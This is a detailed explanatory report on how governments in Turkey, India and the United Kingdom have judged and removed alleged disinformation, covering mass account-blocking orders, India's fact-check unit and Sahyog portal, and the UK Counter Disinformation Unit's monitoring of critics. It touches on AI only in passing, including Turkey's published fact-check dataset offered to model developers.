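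Spreading false information has been a crime in Turkey since 2022, and a center inside the presidency publishes rulings on which claims are false. But the mass blocking of accounts in autumn 2026 was done under an older internet law, which lets a judge block an account without deciding whether any of its posts were false.

### The offence of spreading false information

Erdoğan signed the disinformation law in October 2022, ahead of the elections due the following year. It added Article 217/A to the penal code. The article applies to anyone who publicly spreads untrue information about the country's internal or external security, public order or general health, if they do so solely to create anxiety, fear or panic and in a way that could disturb public peace. The penalty is one to three years in prison, increased by half for people who hide their identity or act for an organisation.

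On paper, the motive requirement is hard to meet, because a prosecutor has to prove that the person wanted only to cause alarm. *Turkey's New Disinformation Law Affects More Than Meets the Eye* (Coşkun, 2022) argued that terms such as "public order" were ambiguous and that an increasingly politicised judiciary would interpret them. The government responded to such criticism by saying that every digital society faces disinformation, states have a duty to regulate it, and platforms had ignored legitimate requests. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on law, accepted that disinformation was a problem but found the law disproportionate. It also warned of a chilling effect, in which people say less because they expect to be watched or punished.

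The first known target was Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, then leader of the CHP. After he alleged that government officials were complicit in drug trafficking and money laundering, the security authorities responded by filing a complaint with prosecutors accusing him of spreading fake news. Coşkun mentions no indictment. The first arrest followed in December 2022, when a court jailed Sinan Aygül, a journalist in the eastern province of Bitlis, over posts about an alleged case of sexual abuse.

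### Blocking an account without proving anything false

Internet Law 5651 gives the authorities a faster option. Article 8 lets them block content when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a listed offence, such as child sexual abuse, obscenity, prostitution, illegal gambling or helping people to use drugs. Article 8/A lets them block it on much vaguer grounds, such as national security, public order and the prevention of crime. Neither article requires anyone to show that a post is false.

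The decision usually belongs to a criminal judgeship of peace, a single judge who handles matters such as warrants and blocking orders. Requests reach the judge in at least two ways: a prosecutor can apply directly, or a government body can draw up a list for the judge to approve. SON TV's *Halis Bayancuk bağlantılı hesaplara erişim engeli kararının ayrıntıları ortaya çıktı!* (2026) describes a July 2026 example of the second route, involving accounts linked to an Islamist preacher. The national police applied to the telecommunications regulator under Article 8/A, and a judge in Ankara approved the resulting block.

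The government has since concentrated blocking powers in a newer agency, the Cybersecurity Presidency. On September 13, 2026, a judge in Istanbul's Bakırköy district ordered blocks on dozens of social media accounts, including those of Amnesty International's Turkish branch and the left-wing newspaper Evrensel. Evrensel's editor said X had told the paper that the Cybersecurity Presidency requested the block on its account, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court orders social media accounts of Amnesty Turkey, rights groups, journalists* (2026).

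### One order, from request to Constitutional Court

The 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace in Bakırköy granted Order 2026/9064, one of the best-documented orders, on September 30, 2026, at the request of the chief prosecutor's office there. It covered more than 100 X accounts, including those of the news site bianet, the journalists İrfan Değirmenci and Şirin Payzın, and EngelliWeb, a Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD) project that documents blocking orders. İFÖD later published details of the order.

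Nobody outside the prosecutor's office knows how it found or chose these accounts. The judge's reasoning is known only in outline. According to İFÖD's *Sansür Dalgası Ekim’de de Sürdü* (2026), the judge found that the posts aimed to disturb public order and could encourage crime. X then hid some of the accounts from users in Turkey.

A week later, bianet (2026) had still not received the order and did not know which of its posts had caused a block on an account with 402,000 followers. It had learned of the decision from an announcement by EngelliWeb. An account holder can't easily appeal an order without knowing that it exists or which posts prompted it.

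The first appeal goes to another criminal judgeship of peace. The news site T24 went through this process at the same time, after a judge blocked its website and X account over alleged "LGBTI+ propaganda". The authorities carried out the block within four hours, according to bianet's *Erişim engeli dört saatte uygulanıyor, T24’ün itirazı beş gündür bekliyor* (2026). T24 appealed on October 1. Istanbul's 1st judgeship had issued the order, and the 2nd judgeship rejected the appeal about a week later, according to Cumhuriyet's *T24'ün erişim engeline yaptığı itiraz reddedildi* (2026). Medyascope's *Gazeteciler hakkındaki erişim engeline itiraz, tek cümleyle reddedildi* (2026) reported that other journalists who appealed that month received a one-sentence rejection.

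İFÖD's appeals for EngelliWeb and bianet also failed. The remaining domestic remedy is an individual application to the Constitutional Court, which İFÖD planned to file for both in early November. In December, İFÖD asked the court to use its pilot procedure, in which one ruling settles a group of similar cases.

Hikmet Adal, bianet's freedom of expression editor and one of the people named in the order, changed his account's username. On October 16 another Bakırköy judge blocked the account again, along with 97 others, this time as part of an investigation into publicly spreading misleading information, the 2022 offence. No court had yet tested whether what the accounts had posted was false.

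### Opposition politicians

İmamoğlu's campaign lost an account in the same way. On July 29, 2026, an Istanbul judge used Article 8/A to order a block on "Cumhurbaşkanlığı Aday Ofisi" (Presidential Candidate Office), an X account that promoted his candidacy. The judge cited national security, public order and the prevention of crime. X hid the account in Turkey on the evening of August 3, as *İmamoğlu'nun Aday Ofisi X Hesabına Türkiye'den Erişim Engeli* (2026) reports.

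X said it had complied because the law required it to, and that it was challenging the order in court. It also said refusing could have led to severe penalties, including a cut in its bandwidth, according to Samanyolu Haber's *X, İmamoğlu'nun 'Cumhurbaşkanlığı Aday Ofisi' hesabına getirilen erişim engelini yargıya taşıdı* (2026). X had already challenged a block on another of İmamoğlu's accounts in May 2025, and that case was still pending at the Constitutional Court fifteen months later. With delays this long, a candidate could be without an account for a whole campaign even if the challenge eventually succeeds.

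On October 14, the authorities also blocked the X account of the Workers' Party of Turkey (TİP), which has seats in parliament. The account had 582,000 followers.

### The autumn of 2026

İFÖD counted at least 4,947 X accounts that the authorities targeted in three months: 1,270 in September, 867 in October and 2,810 in November. İFÖD's *Üç Ayda On Yılın Toplamı Aşıldı* (2026) compares this with just over 4,800 accounts between May 2015 and the end of 2025. The increase is very large, though the comparison overstates it somewhat because the new figure includes blocks under both Article 8 and Article 8/A, while the older one covers only Article 8/A.

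The figure counts orders rather than accounts that disappeared. When İFÖD checked, X had not hidden several of the largest accounts targeted in November, including that of Nasuh Mahruki, a writer who founded a well-known search and rescue group.

Some of the total is unrelated to politics. On November 23, the Interior Ministry announced that five days of cyber operations had identified 4,404 accounts and people and led to blocking and removal decisions for 1,177 web addresses. İFÖD says investigations into illegal gambling and obscenity account for only part of the total, and that mass blocks on political content contributed heavily to November's increase. İFÖD gives no breakdown, so the political share is unknown.

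A crisis in Turkish investment funds broke on September 15, and judges began blocking accounts that discussed it. In a separate count, *Access to 2,203 social media accounts that discussed the fund crisis blocked*, Korkut found that 2,063 of the accounts were on X, which would be about 42% of İFÖD's total if both counts covered the same accounts. Judges blocked 62% of the addresses in the second half of September.

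Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026) reports that the government has justified the blocks on grounds of public safety. That argument has some force in the fund crisis, since a false rumour about a fund can make investors rush to withdraw their money. But the orders covered whole accounts, including any future posts, and 58 of those accounts belonged to news organisations and journalists. The judges also handled the cases in bulk. The 7th judgeship in Bakırköy used three rulings to block 456 addresses connected with the crisis, an average of 152 per ruling, and it is hard to see how a judge could have weighed each one separately.

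On November 27, ten girls from a state children's home and three staff members were out of contact for many hours during a trip to a national park. Searchers found them alive the next day. Istanbul prosecutors then opened an investigation into accounts that had shared "untrue information and allegations" about the incident, and on November 30 the authorities blocked at least 367 accounts. The timing suggests a connection, but İFÖD does not say how many of the 367 had posted about the girls.

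Other blocks are much harder to connect with public safety. During COP31, the UN climate summit, the authorities blocked environmental groups that had posted about the summit, as well as accounts that had shared footage of Erdoğan taking the arm of Azerbaijan's president. They also blocked accounts that had revived an authentic 2019 television clip in which Burhanettin Duran uses a polite honorific for Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Duran is the president's head of communications, and his directorate includes the government's fact-checking center.

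### Blocking the people who count the blocks

The main source for these numbers has itself been blocked on X. In September a judge blocked the account of Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who co-founded İFÖD. Bianet's *Turkey blocks X account of rights advocate monitoring online censorship* (2026) reports that Akdeniz said at the time that he did not know which court had made the decision or why, and could not appeal an order that nobody had served on him. EngelliWeb's account was blocked on September 30, and İFÖD's own on October 5, along with at least 88 others that night. By November İFÖD had still not received the decision about its account.

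In November an Ankara judge blocked news about allegations that Ahmet Şık, a TİP member of parliament, had made against Justice Minister Akın Gürlek. The same order blocked an EngelliWeb notice announcing an earlier block on news about Gürlek. İFÖD still publishes its count of blocks on its website, but fewer people in Turkey will come across it on social media. The count is a minimum because İFÖD can only include the blocks it discovers.

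In September 2026 Justice Minister Gürlek's ministry announced that it would set up "Bureaus for Combating Disinformation" in courthouses. soL Haber's *Yeni sansür mekanizmasını Akın Gürlek duyurdu* predicted that the bureaus and the Cybersecurity Presidency would compete to censor faster. That is a critic's forecast, and its accuracy depends on what powers the bureaus receive. But their independence is a concern, because Gürlek chairs the council that appoints and disciplines Turkey's judges and prosecutors, and judges have already blocked several sets of reports about him.

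### What AI does, as far as anyone can tell

There is no public evidence that AI selected the accounts that judges blocked in autumn 2026. The published grounds for the orders refer to public order and national security but do not describe how anyone found the accounts.

Many of the targets were so prominent that nobody had to search for them. T24 had 1.9 million followers on X, and the opposition broadcaster Halk TV had 3 million. But İFÖD obtained follower numbers for 795 of the accounts blocked in October, and 625 of them had no more than 10,000 followers. Somebody had to find those smaller accounts. An AI classifier could have done it, but so could a keyword search, complaints from the public or a team of officers.

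The police do say they use AI on social media, though for a different purpose. They use AI programs to identify bots, or automated accounts, and then report them to the judicial authorities, according to Daily Sabah's *Social media bots under surveillance amid Turkey’s fake news woes* (2022). In June 2022 Seyit Ahmet Dikici, deputy director of the police cybercrimes department, said that bots had written 23% of the 145 million tweets that more than 12 million accounts posted in May. He also linked almost half of the bots targeting Turkey to the PKK or to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which the government classes as a terrorist organisation.

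These figures are impossible to check because the police did not define a bot, give a false positive rate or explain how they attributed accounts to either group. The article also mentions bots that post slightly altered versions of the same message about politicians, but party volunteers can do this too.

A bot detector would be a poor explanation for order 2026/9064, because the accounts İFÖD named belonged to real journalists and organisations.

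### The official verdicts as training data

Turkey's Center for Countering Disinformation publishes bulletins that pair claims from social media with an official verdict. The center is part of the Directorate of Communications, which answers to the president, so it rules on claims about the government it serves. None of the documented blocking orders cites one of its verdicts. The government's clearest known use of AI concerns what models say about Turkey.

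In April 2026 Duran said that he wanted the bulletins to become a core reference for AI systems. TRT World's *Türkiye targets AI misinformation with new data push* (2026) reported that his staff had tested five large language models on datasets prepared that month and concluded that the models were still weak at resisting disinformation. TRT World, which belongs to the state broadcaster, did not name the models or explain how the officials had scored them. If the officials treated the center's verdicts as the correct answers, a model would have lost points for disagreeing with the government, even if the government was wrong.

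The Directorate of Communications has also published the bulletins on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It describes the dataset as about 2,810 verified claims in Turkish and English, on topics including earthquakes, elections, migration and the economy. (İFÖD's count of blocked accounts for November is coincidentally the same.) Anyone may use the data, and the directorate hopes it will help developers build models that detect disinformation in Turkish.

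Many of the verdicts may well be right. False reports after an earthquake can send rescuers to the wrong place, and a public record of corrections is useful to researchers. But the labels don't distinguish factual corrections from political denials, so a classifier trained on them would reproduce the center's judgments on elections and the economy as well as on earthquakes.

The dataset has only a few thousand records, a tiny fraction of the text that developers use to train a large language model, so adding them would probably change little. They could have much more effect if a developer used them to fine-tune a small model that filters Turkish posts, or if a chatbot looked up the bulletins before answering. A platform that adopted such a filter could, without a court order, reduce the reach of posts that contradict the center. There is no public evidence that a developer or platform has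 used the dataset in these ways.

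## India: a government unit to judge news about the government

In 2023 the Indian government introduced a rule under which a platform could lose its legal protection if it kept up a post about the government that a government unit had labelled false. The verdicts of Turkey's presidential center have no such legal force. The Bombay High Court struck down the Indian rule in September 2024, before the unit had used the power.

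Legal challenges have had less effect on two related projects. In 2018, after a critical hearing in the Supreme Court, a ministry dropped a tender for software to profile social media users, but the state company that handled the tender soon asked for similar tools. Since October 2024, officials have sent removal notices to platforms through a government website called Sahyog (Hindi for "collaboration"), and no court has stopped its use.

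The national incumbent is Prime Minister Narendra Modi, whose Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has governed since 2014. The opposition includes the Congress party, the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), regional parties, and many journalists and comedians. But India is a federation, and parties that oppose Modi nationally have been the incumbents in states, where they directed the police.

### The hub of 2018

In April 2018 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting invited bids for a "Social Media Communication Hub". BECIL, a state-owned engineering company that runs tenders for the ministry, had sought staff and software for an earlier hub of the same name in its *Request for Proposal* (2015).

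The software was to collect material from social networks, blogs, news sites, forums and email. SFLC.in's *Social Media Communications Hub*, an analysis by a digital rights group, quotes a requirement for a "360 degree view of the people who are creating buzz". The software would let officials identify influential users, scroll back through each one's conversations, and merge conversations from different platforms.

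NDTV (2018) reported that the hub would also have analysed sentiment, identified "fake news" and put out posts with a "positive slant for India". The same operation would therefore have decided which stories were false and promoted the government's own version of events. The tender also asked for real-time monitoring of "competitors". That could mean opposition parties, but the tender also mentions brand campaigns, so the wording may come from a marketing template.

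Mahua Moitra, a legislator from the opposition Trinamool Congress, challenged the plan in the Supreme Court. The court remarked that the plan would be "like creating a surveillance state", according to LiveLaw. On August 3, 2018, 17 days before the bids were due to be opened, the government told the court that it had dropped the plan. The court closed the case without ruling on what a ministry may collect.

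*MIB proposes to strengthen govt-citizen interface* describes another BECIL tender about four months later, in December 2018, that again included sentiment analysis. BECIL's *Selection of agency for Social Media Communication HUB* (2019) required analysis for the Election Commission to align with "the government agenda", even though the commission has to be neutral between the government and its challengers. BECIL may have copied the phrase from an older document. A May 2020 tender called for bidders to find "key influencers behind disinformation" and their locations, according to Newslaundry (2020). Another required a tool to detect coordinated campaigns and map links between those involved. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed this as a threat to freedom of association. These documents show what officials wanted to buy, but not whether any supplier delivered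 it.

### How the fact-check rule put pressure on platforms

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives platforms "safe harbour", meaning immunity from liability for what their users post. Under the 2023 amendment, the central government would set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" content about its own business. The law firm Majmudar & Partners (2024) explains that a platform would lose its immunity if it failed to remove content the unit had flagged. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) predicted that the unit would consist entirely of government appointees.

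The rule did not need to order removals to get posts taken down, because platforms have little reason to defend any single post. Suppose a platform earns one rupee from a post and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that keeping it up will lead to a one-million-rupee judgment. The expected cost is 100 rupees, so the platform will remove the post even though it is almost certainly lawful. The person who wrote the post bears most of the loss and has no say in the decision.

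Kunal Kamra, a comedian who often mocks the government, and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government promised the court that it would not set up the unit while the case was being heard, and extended that promise 11 times, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024). On January 31, 2024, the two judges split: Justice G.S. Patel would have struck down the rule and Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it. The government formally established the unit on March 20, a month before voting began in a general election. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day.

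### The judgment, and the government's case

The High Court gave the deciding vote to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who sided with Patel on September 20, 2024. The court issued its final order six days later, according to JSA's *Bombay High Court decision on fact-checking rule and its implications* (2024).

Chandurkar held that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a profession, and went beyond the Act under which the government had made it. The constitution lets the state restrict speech on listed grounds, such as public order and defamation, but not for falsity alone. He also saw no reason to police a statement online that a newspaper could print freely. NDTV reported that he found the phrase "fake, false and misleading" vague. Above all, the rule made the government the final judge of "fake news" about itself, according to Bar & Bench's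 *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*.

This last objection rests on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. If a newspaper accuses a ministry of hiding deaths, the ministry has an interest in finding the report false, and the rule would have given that finding legal consequences. The government's lawyers replied that the government knows the facts about its own business best. They also said that the rule did not cover opinion or satire, and that a platform could keep a flagged post up with a disclaimer and defend it in court. Gokhale largely accepted these arguments.

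A ministry often does know best whether news about its work is true. It can tell whether a circular about a new benefit is genuine, and a quick correction can protect people from fraud. But it also knows best what it has hidden, so its knowledge helps the public only when it is honest. It can correct errors without threatening anyone, and the government's press office already runs a fact-checking service. The chance to argue the case in court is of little use to an author if it depends on a platform paying to defend a stranger's post.

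### What happens to a Sahyog notice

The judgment did not affect another part of Section 79, clause (3)(b), under which a platform loses its immunity if it fails to act after the government notifies it of unlawful material. For years the government used Section 69A to block content. Only two ministries could issue blocking orders, on limited grounds such as security and public order, and a committee of senior officials examined the requests. In October 2023 the IT ministry told all central and state agencies and police forces that they could send notices under Section 79(3)(b) themselves, about anything "prohibited under any law".

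The home ministry's cybercrime center built Sahyog, which speeds up this process. The Wire (2026) obtained Sahyog's manuals for platforms and officials. An official selects a platform from a menu, enters one web address or uploads many at once, and picks one or more ready-made reasons. Supporting evidence is optional. The notice goes directly to the platform, which can ask for more information or explain why it won't comply. An authorized officer decides whether to accept the explanation.

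If a platform does not respond within 36 hours, it receives a demand to explain itself. Twelve hours later, the official can upload a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation. The manuals do not provide for independent review, and their list of "stakeholders" omits the people who wrote the posts.

The grounds for a notice include child sexual abuse material, fraud and data leaks, but also "fake news" and misinformation. An official who dislikes a report about his own ministry can therefore call it false and put the platform's immunity at risk, much as the fact-check unit would have.

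### How many notices there are

The published totals differ enormously because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to 19 platforms through Sahyog | October 2024 to October 2025 | 2,312 |
| Items the home ministry reported blocked under Section 79(3)(b) | Up to March 31, 2025 | 111,185 |
| The IT ministry's own blocking orders | 2025 | about 24,300 |
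| All government removal requests to X | January to June 2025 | 29,118 |
| Items that Meta restricted in India | July to December 2025 | about 41,400 |

The first two rows are compatible, since one order can list hundreds of addresses. The home ministry's total also appears to include months before the Sahyog portal existed. The Wire puts the total at 290 items a day, which implies that the count began in mid-March 2024, seven months before the portal opened.

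The increase in orders and restrictions is clearer than their total number. The IT ministry's orders roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to *Three Justifications—and the AI Accelerant—of India’s Digital Censorship Infrastructure* (Gupta, 2026). Apar Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation and is a lawyer in several of the cases, but these figures come from the Indian Express. Meta's restrictions nearly tripled in a year, according to The News Minute's *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*. More than half of them followed court orders that police had submitted about AI-generated content depicting local politicians. The totals do not show how much of that content was deceptive and how much was satire.

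### Notices against critics, from several parties

The best evidence about individual notices comes from X's lawsuit against the government. Reuters reviewed 2,500 pages of filings for an investigation that Dawn republished. Agencies ordered X to remove about 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025, and the home ministry's cybercrime center issued more than 70% of the notices.

Many notices concerned real misinformation, but others are very hard to defend. Police in Satara wanted X to remove a 2023 post that called a senior ruling-party politician "useless", saying it could create "serious communal tension". The railways ministry tried to have news coverage removed of a stampede that killed 18 people at New Delhi's main station. The ministry was responsible for the station, so it had the same conflict of interest that troubled the Bombay court.

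In another case, the cybercrime center asked X to remove three posts with images of Jay Shah, a cricket official, beside a woman in a bikini. Officials said the images were fabricated, and Shah may have had good grounds to complain. But the center is part of the ministry run by his father, Home Minister Amit Shah, and its officials objected in the notices that the posts "dishonour prominent office bearers and VIPs".

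State governments run by Modi's rivals used the same power against their own critics. Police in West Bengal, then governed by the Trinamool Congress, objected to a BJP member's picture of the chief minister in an astronaut suit. The News Minute's *TN, Maharashtra, Bihar and WB police cite contested law* describes how police in Chennai, Tamil Nadu, targeted 18 tweets, including a cartoon from a channel run by the state's main opposition party. According to The Reporters' Collective, a police notice from Punjab led to the removal of a page critical of the state's AAP government, though AAP has complained of censorship by Modi's government. The central government still accounts for by far the largest share of the documented notices to X.

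By August 2026, Meta had restricted posts by AAP, its leader Arvind Kejriwal and the youth wing of Congress. A Meta employee told reporters that posts made unavailable in India had not broken the company's own rules and that Meta had acted on legal notices.

### Little sign that AI chose the posts

Sahyog automates the sending of notices. There is no public evidence that it also finds posts, or that an AI classifier selected any of the posts described above. The Chennai notices followed two complaints. The officer who signed the Satara notice could not recall it, but said police sometimes look for offensive viral content themselves. The Satara post was at least a year old and came from an account with a few hundred followers, so somebody probably searched for it or reported it. A keyword search would have been enough to find it.

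There is better evidence of automation at the platforms that receive takedown requests. India is now one of a few countries where Facebook and Instagram can "automatically restrict content, at scale", according to a company source cited by The Hindu and quoted in The Wire. In April 2026 police in Goa sent a one-page complaint accusing an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers of defaming the chief minister and others. The police did not identify any specific post, and Meta blocked the whole account in India. Even when Meta agrees that a removal was unlawful, it waits for the government to issue an unblocking order before restoring the content.

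### X's lawsuit and the rules since

X refused to join Sahyog and sued in March 2025. It argued that the government may block content only under Section 69A, subject to its safeguards. The government called X's description of Sahyog as a censorship portal "condemnable" and noted that 38 companies, including Google and Amazon, had joined, according to Asia News Network's *Why is X suing the Indian government over censorship?*. The government also gave the court a report on nearly 300 posts it considered unlawful, including child sexual abuse material and hoaxes. A fast channel is useful for handling such material, but that does not justify using it for complaints about cartoons.

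On September 24, 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in a 351-page judgment that called Sahyog "an instrument of public good". He held that X, a foreign company, could not invoke a right to free speech that the constitution grants to citizens. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* describes the court's treatment of the constitutional limits on censorship as only "lip service". In practice, the citizens who could invoke the right often never see the notice against them.

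X appealed, as did DigiPub, an association of online news outlets. Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought separate challenges in the Bombay High Court. On July 22, 2026, the Supreme Court paused all four cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). Officials can keep using the portal in the meantime. In August, X was also asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that X join Sahyog, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

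Meanwhile the government has limited who may issue notices but given platforms less time to comply. Since November 15, 2025, only senior officials may issue them, which for the police means a deputy inspector general or above. But in August 2026 the journalist Sachin Gupta said that lower-ranking inspectors had sent X two notices about his posts, and that their superiors told him they didn't know about the notices. Since February 20, 2026, platforms have had three hours to comply instead of up to 36, which leaves little time to check whether a post is illegal or even whether a notice is genuine.

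In November 2026, X told the Delhi High Court that an impostor had sent takedown notices in the name of the Delhi Police, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). A portal with verified logins could make such forgeries harder, which is an argument for Sahyog, but it would not stop a genuine officer from misusing the system.

Further draft rules from March and April 2026 would make a platform's immunity depend on following the IT ministry's advisories and directions. Amnesty International (2026) objects that the government could issue these without parliamentary or public scrutiny. Some critics believe the drafts would also let a committee of officials take over the role the Bombay High Court denied to the fact-check unit.

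## United Kingdom: the counter-disinformation unit that logged critics

The British government's Counter Disinformation Unit could only report posts to platforms, and the companies decided what to do about them. It could not threaten a platform's legal immunity the way India's fact-check unit would have. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, the unit and its contractor also recorded lawful criticism of government policy, including posts by academics and campaigners.

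The Conservatives were the incumbents until Labour won the election of July 2024. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found three critics of the government in reports by government monitoring units: Labour's leader, Keir Starmer; the Green MP Caroline Lucas; and David Davis, a former Conservative minister who had questioned his own party's lockdown policy. Starmer became prime minister after the election and inherited the unit's successor.

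Much of the evidence comes from two witness statements to the public inquiry into the pandemic. Susannah Storey (2024), a senior civil servant who oversaw the unit, wrote one, and Silkie Carlo (2024), the director of Big Brother Watch, wrote the other. Carlo wants the government to suspend the unit's work, but most of her examples come from official documents.

### A remit that grew with each crisis

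In 2019 the government set up a Counter Disinformation Cell, a temporary group of officials from several departments. It was meant to operate only at times of high risk, mainly elections. The cell worked on the general election that December and started up again on March 5, 2020 to deal with Covid-19. Over the following months it became a permanent unit in the culture department (DCMS), with six to ten core staff and about 25 at the peak.

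The subject matter grew too. According to Storey, the pandemic remit covered public health, public safety, vulnerable groups and disinformation about "the UK's reputation". Because analysts could rarely tell whether somebody meant to deceive, they also covered misinformation, false content spread without that intent. The unit later turned to the war in Ukraine.

The unit had good reasons for much of this work. False claims that 5G caused Covid-19 led people to damage phone masts, which could have cut others off from the emergency services. In March 2022 the Russian Embassy tweeted that the injured women at a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol were actors. The unit reported the tweet, and Twitter removed it.

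Ministers decided what the unit should work on, whereas France limits its agency to foreign interference. The Law Gazette reported that Gavin Millar, a barrister who wrote a legal commentary for Big Brother Watch, saw no "clear statutory basis" for the monitoring.

The unit came closest to domestic politics in its work on public health. Lockdowns, vaccine passports and the vaccination of children were health measures and also some of the most disputed policies of the day. An analyst looking for threats to public health would come across the government's critics even if nobody had ordered a search for them. Capture, in which a body meant to serve the public ends up serving those in power, can happen this way without a plot, through a series of extensions to its remit that each seem reasonable.

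In October 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. The science and technology department, DSIT, now runs it. DSIT's privacy notice, *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), says the team focuses on the greatest risks to public safety and national security, as agreed by ministers. Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) reports that the team's internal policy requires only that monitoring serve an "identifiable and legitimate policy objective" of the department. The group objects that government policy can cover almost anything.

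### How a lawful post ended up in a report

Once ministers had agreed on a topic, analysts or a contractor searched public posts for related keywords. They grouped the results into "narratives", or recurring storylines, and wrote reports for officials in several departments. Staff consulted sources such as National Health Service guidance, the BBC and the fact-checking organisation Full Fact to decide whether a new claim was true.

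If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, an analyst could recommend flagging it. The compliance policy of the Counter Disinformation Unit (2025), which the inquiry has published, required the analyst to note which rule the post broke, how many people it had reached, and whether it might be a legitimate opinion. Storey says that a more experienced or senior colleague reviewed every recommendation, and that borderline cases went to a senior civil servant.

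Logically, a company that received three contracts worth a total of £1.93 million, did much of the monitoring from January 2021 to August 2023. It used AI and its own software to follow narratives online, according to Storey. Nobody has established whether software or a person chose the posts described below, or how often Logically's tools were wrong.

One of them was a tweet in which Mark Johnson, Big Brother Watch's advocacy manager, shared a petition on Parliament's website against vaccine passports. More than 275,000 people had signed it, and the government was still consulting on the policy. A "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" by Logically included the tweet, although the petition made no claims about the vaccine itself. A keyword search for vaccine passports would have found the tweet, but somebody should then have noticed that it contained no disinformation.

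Logically marked one of Carlo's own tweets, which compared the effects of vaccine passports with those of compulsory vaccination, as a possible breach of Twitter's rules. It told the government that the tweet "distorts facts" and supported the narrative that passports "are a form of mandatory vaccination". Whether a rule that restricts unvaccinated people amounts to compulsion is a political judgment. Once an analyst had listed one answer as a disinformation narrative, any post that argued for it could count as disinformation.

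Logically also recorded posts by Alexandre de Figueiredo, a statistician who studies public confidence in vaccines. He had questioned whether all children needed a Covid-19 vaccine. Experts disagreed about this at the time, and the government's own vaccine advisers had at first recommended against offering the vaccine to all teenagers.

The entry about Lucas had even less to do with health. A Logically report on disinformation around the 2021 local elections included a news article about a meeting between the Speaker of the House of Commons and several MPs, among them Lucas. The MPs had raised concerns about what they called Prime Minister Boris Johnson's "lies". Even if such an accusation is unfair or false, officials who answer to the prime minister should not be the ones investigating it.

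The unit itself made the entry about Davis in May 2020. The entry listed him among influential Twitter users whose posts "were highly critical of the government", but did not identify any particular post. In the preceding weeks Davis had questioned the mathematics behind an influential lockdown model. Carlo says Davis spread no misinformation.

### Two other teams that watched critics

Some well-known examples came from other parts of government. The Rapid Response Unit, a media monitoring team in the Cabinet Office, alerted other departments to an article in which the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan asked whether the six-person limit on gatherings was arbitrary. The same team put Davis in a "vaccine hesitancy" report for arguing that vaccine passports were discriminatory, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023).

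Emails show that in November 2020 the unit alerted the health department to a Daily Mail article questioning the government's Covid-19 modelling, warning that it could "affect compliance" with restrictions. Carlo says the emails identified no errors in the article. The health department nevertheless called it "misleading" on Twitter, then deleted the tweet before the newspaper published an article accusing the department of censorship. The officials may have been right that the article would make people less careful. But almost any effective criticism of a policy makes people less willing to follow it, so officials who judge articles by their effect on compliance would see persuasive critics as the greatest threat.

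The army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, supported the Rapid Response Unit. In March 2020 it prepared a presentation about a Guardian journalist's report that Britain would not join a European Union purchasing scheme. The brigade classed the report as "malinformation", which it defined as potentially truthful information intended to cause harm. The government confirmed the story within days.

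An anonymous soldier told Big Brother Watch that Cabinet Office feedback directed what the brigade searched for the next day, and that officials were keen to hear what the public thought of their Covid response. His account of the feedback is hard to check. The Ministry of Defence said the work was entirely "internationally focused", but almost all the material in another presentation from that month was domestic speech, including criticism by Lucas.

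### The government's answer

The UK government responded in June 2023 with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. It said that the Counter Disinformation Unit studied narratives, had never monitored individuals and did not monitor political debate, and that platforms decided what to do about the posts it reported. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister added that the material "may incidentally include" names and social media handles.

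The claim about individuals is partly right. The compliance policy forbids staff from searching for people by name or building up a picture of a private individual, and the entries above are all consistent with searches by topic. Officials finalised the policy only in March 2023, although Storey says it set down existing practice. Searches by topic can still produce records about people. A report from August 2021 identified individuals who had shared a newspaper story about compulsory booster vaccinations for care home staff, and commented on their apparent attitudes to vaccines.

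Some names were incidental, such as a handle that forms part of a link, but an analyst chose to name Davis as an example of a critic. Big Brother Watch says in *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) that it has seen hundreds of pages containing a significant amount of identifiable information. Because those pages came from people who had asked for their own data, they were bound to contain names and cannot show how common names were in the unit's other reports.

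The documents contradict the government's claim that the unit did not monitor political debate, because the petition and the article about Johnson's honesty were plainly part of it. The government also said the unit never referred posts by journalists or politicians to platforms, and the published entries do not disprove this. But that protection did not cover academics, campaigners or ordinary voters.

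Platforms made the final decision, and they often disagreed with the unit. X, formerly Twitter, told Big Brother Watch that 58% of the posts the unit flagged between November 2020 and February 2023 had not broken its rules. This supports the claim that Twitter judged the reports for itself, but it undermines the assurance that the unit reported only posts it had carefully assessed as breaches, especially since Twitter's Covid-19 rules were broad at the time. The government has said that over 90% of its referrals during the pandemic turned out to be breaches. The two figures may cover different platforms and periods, but the government has not published the data that would explain the gap.

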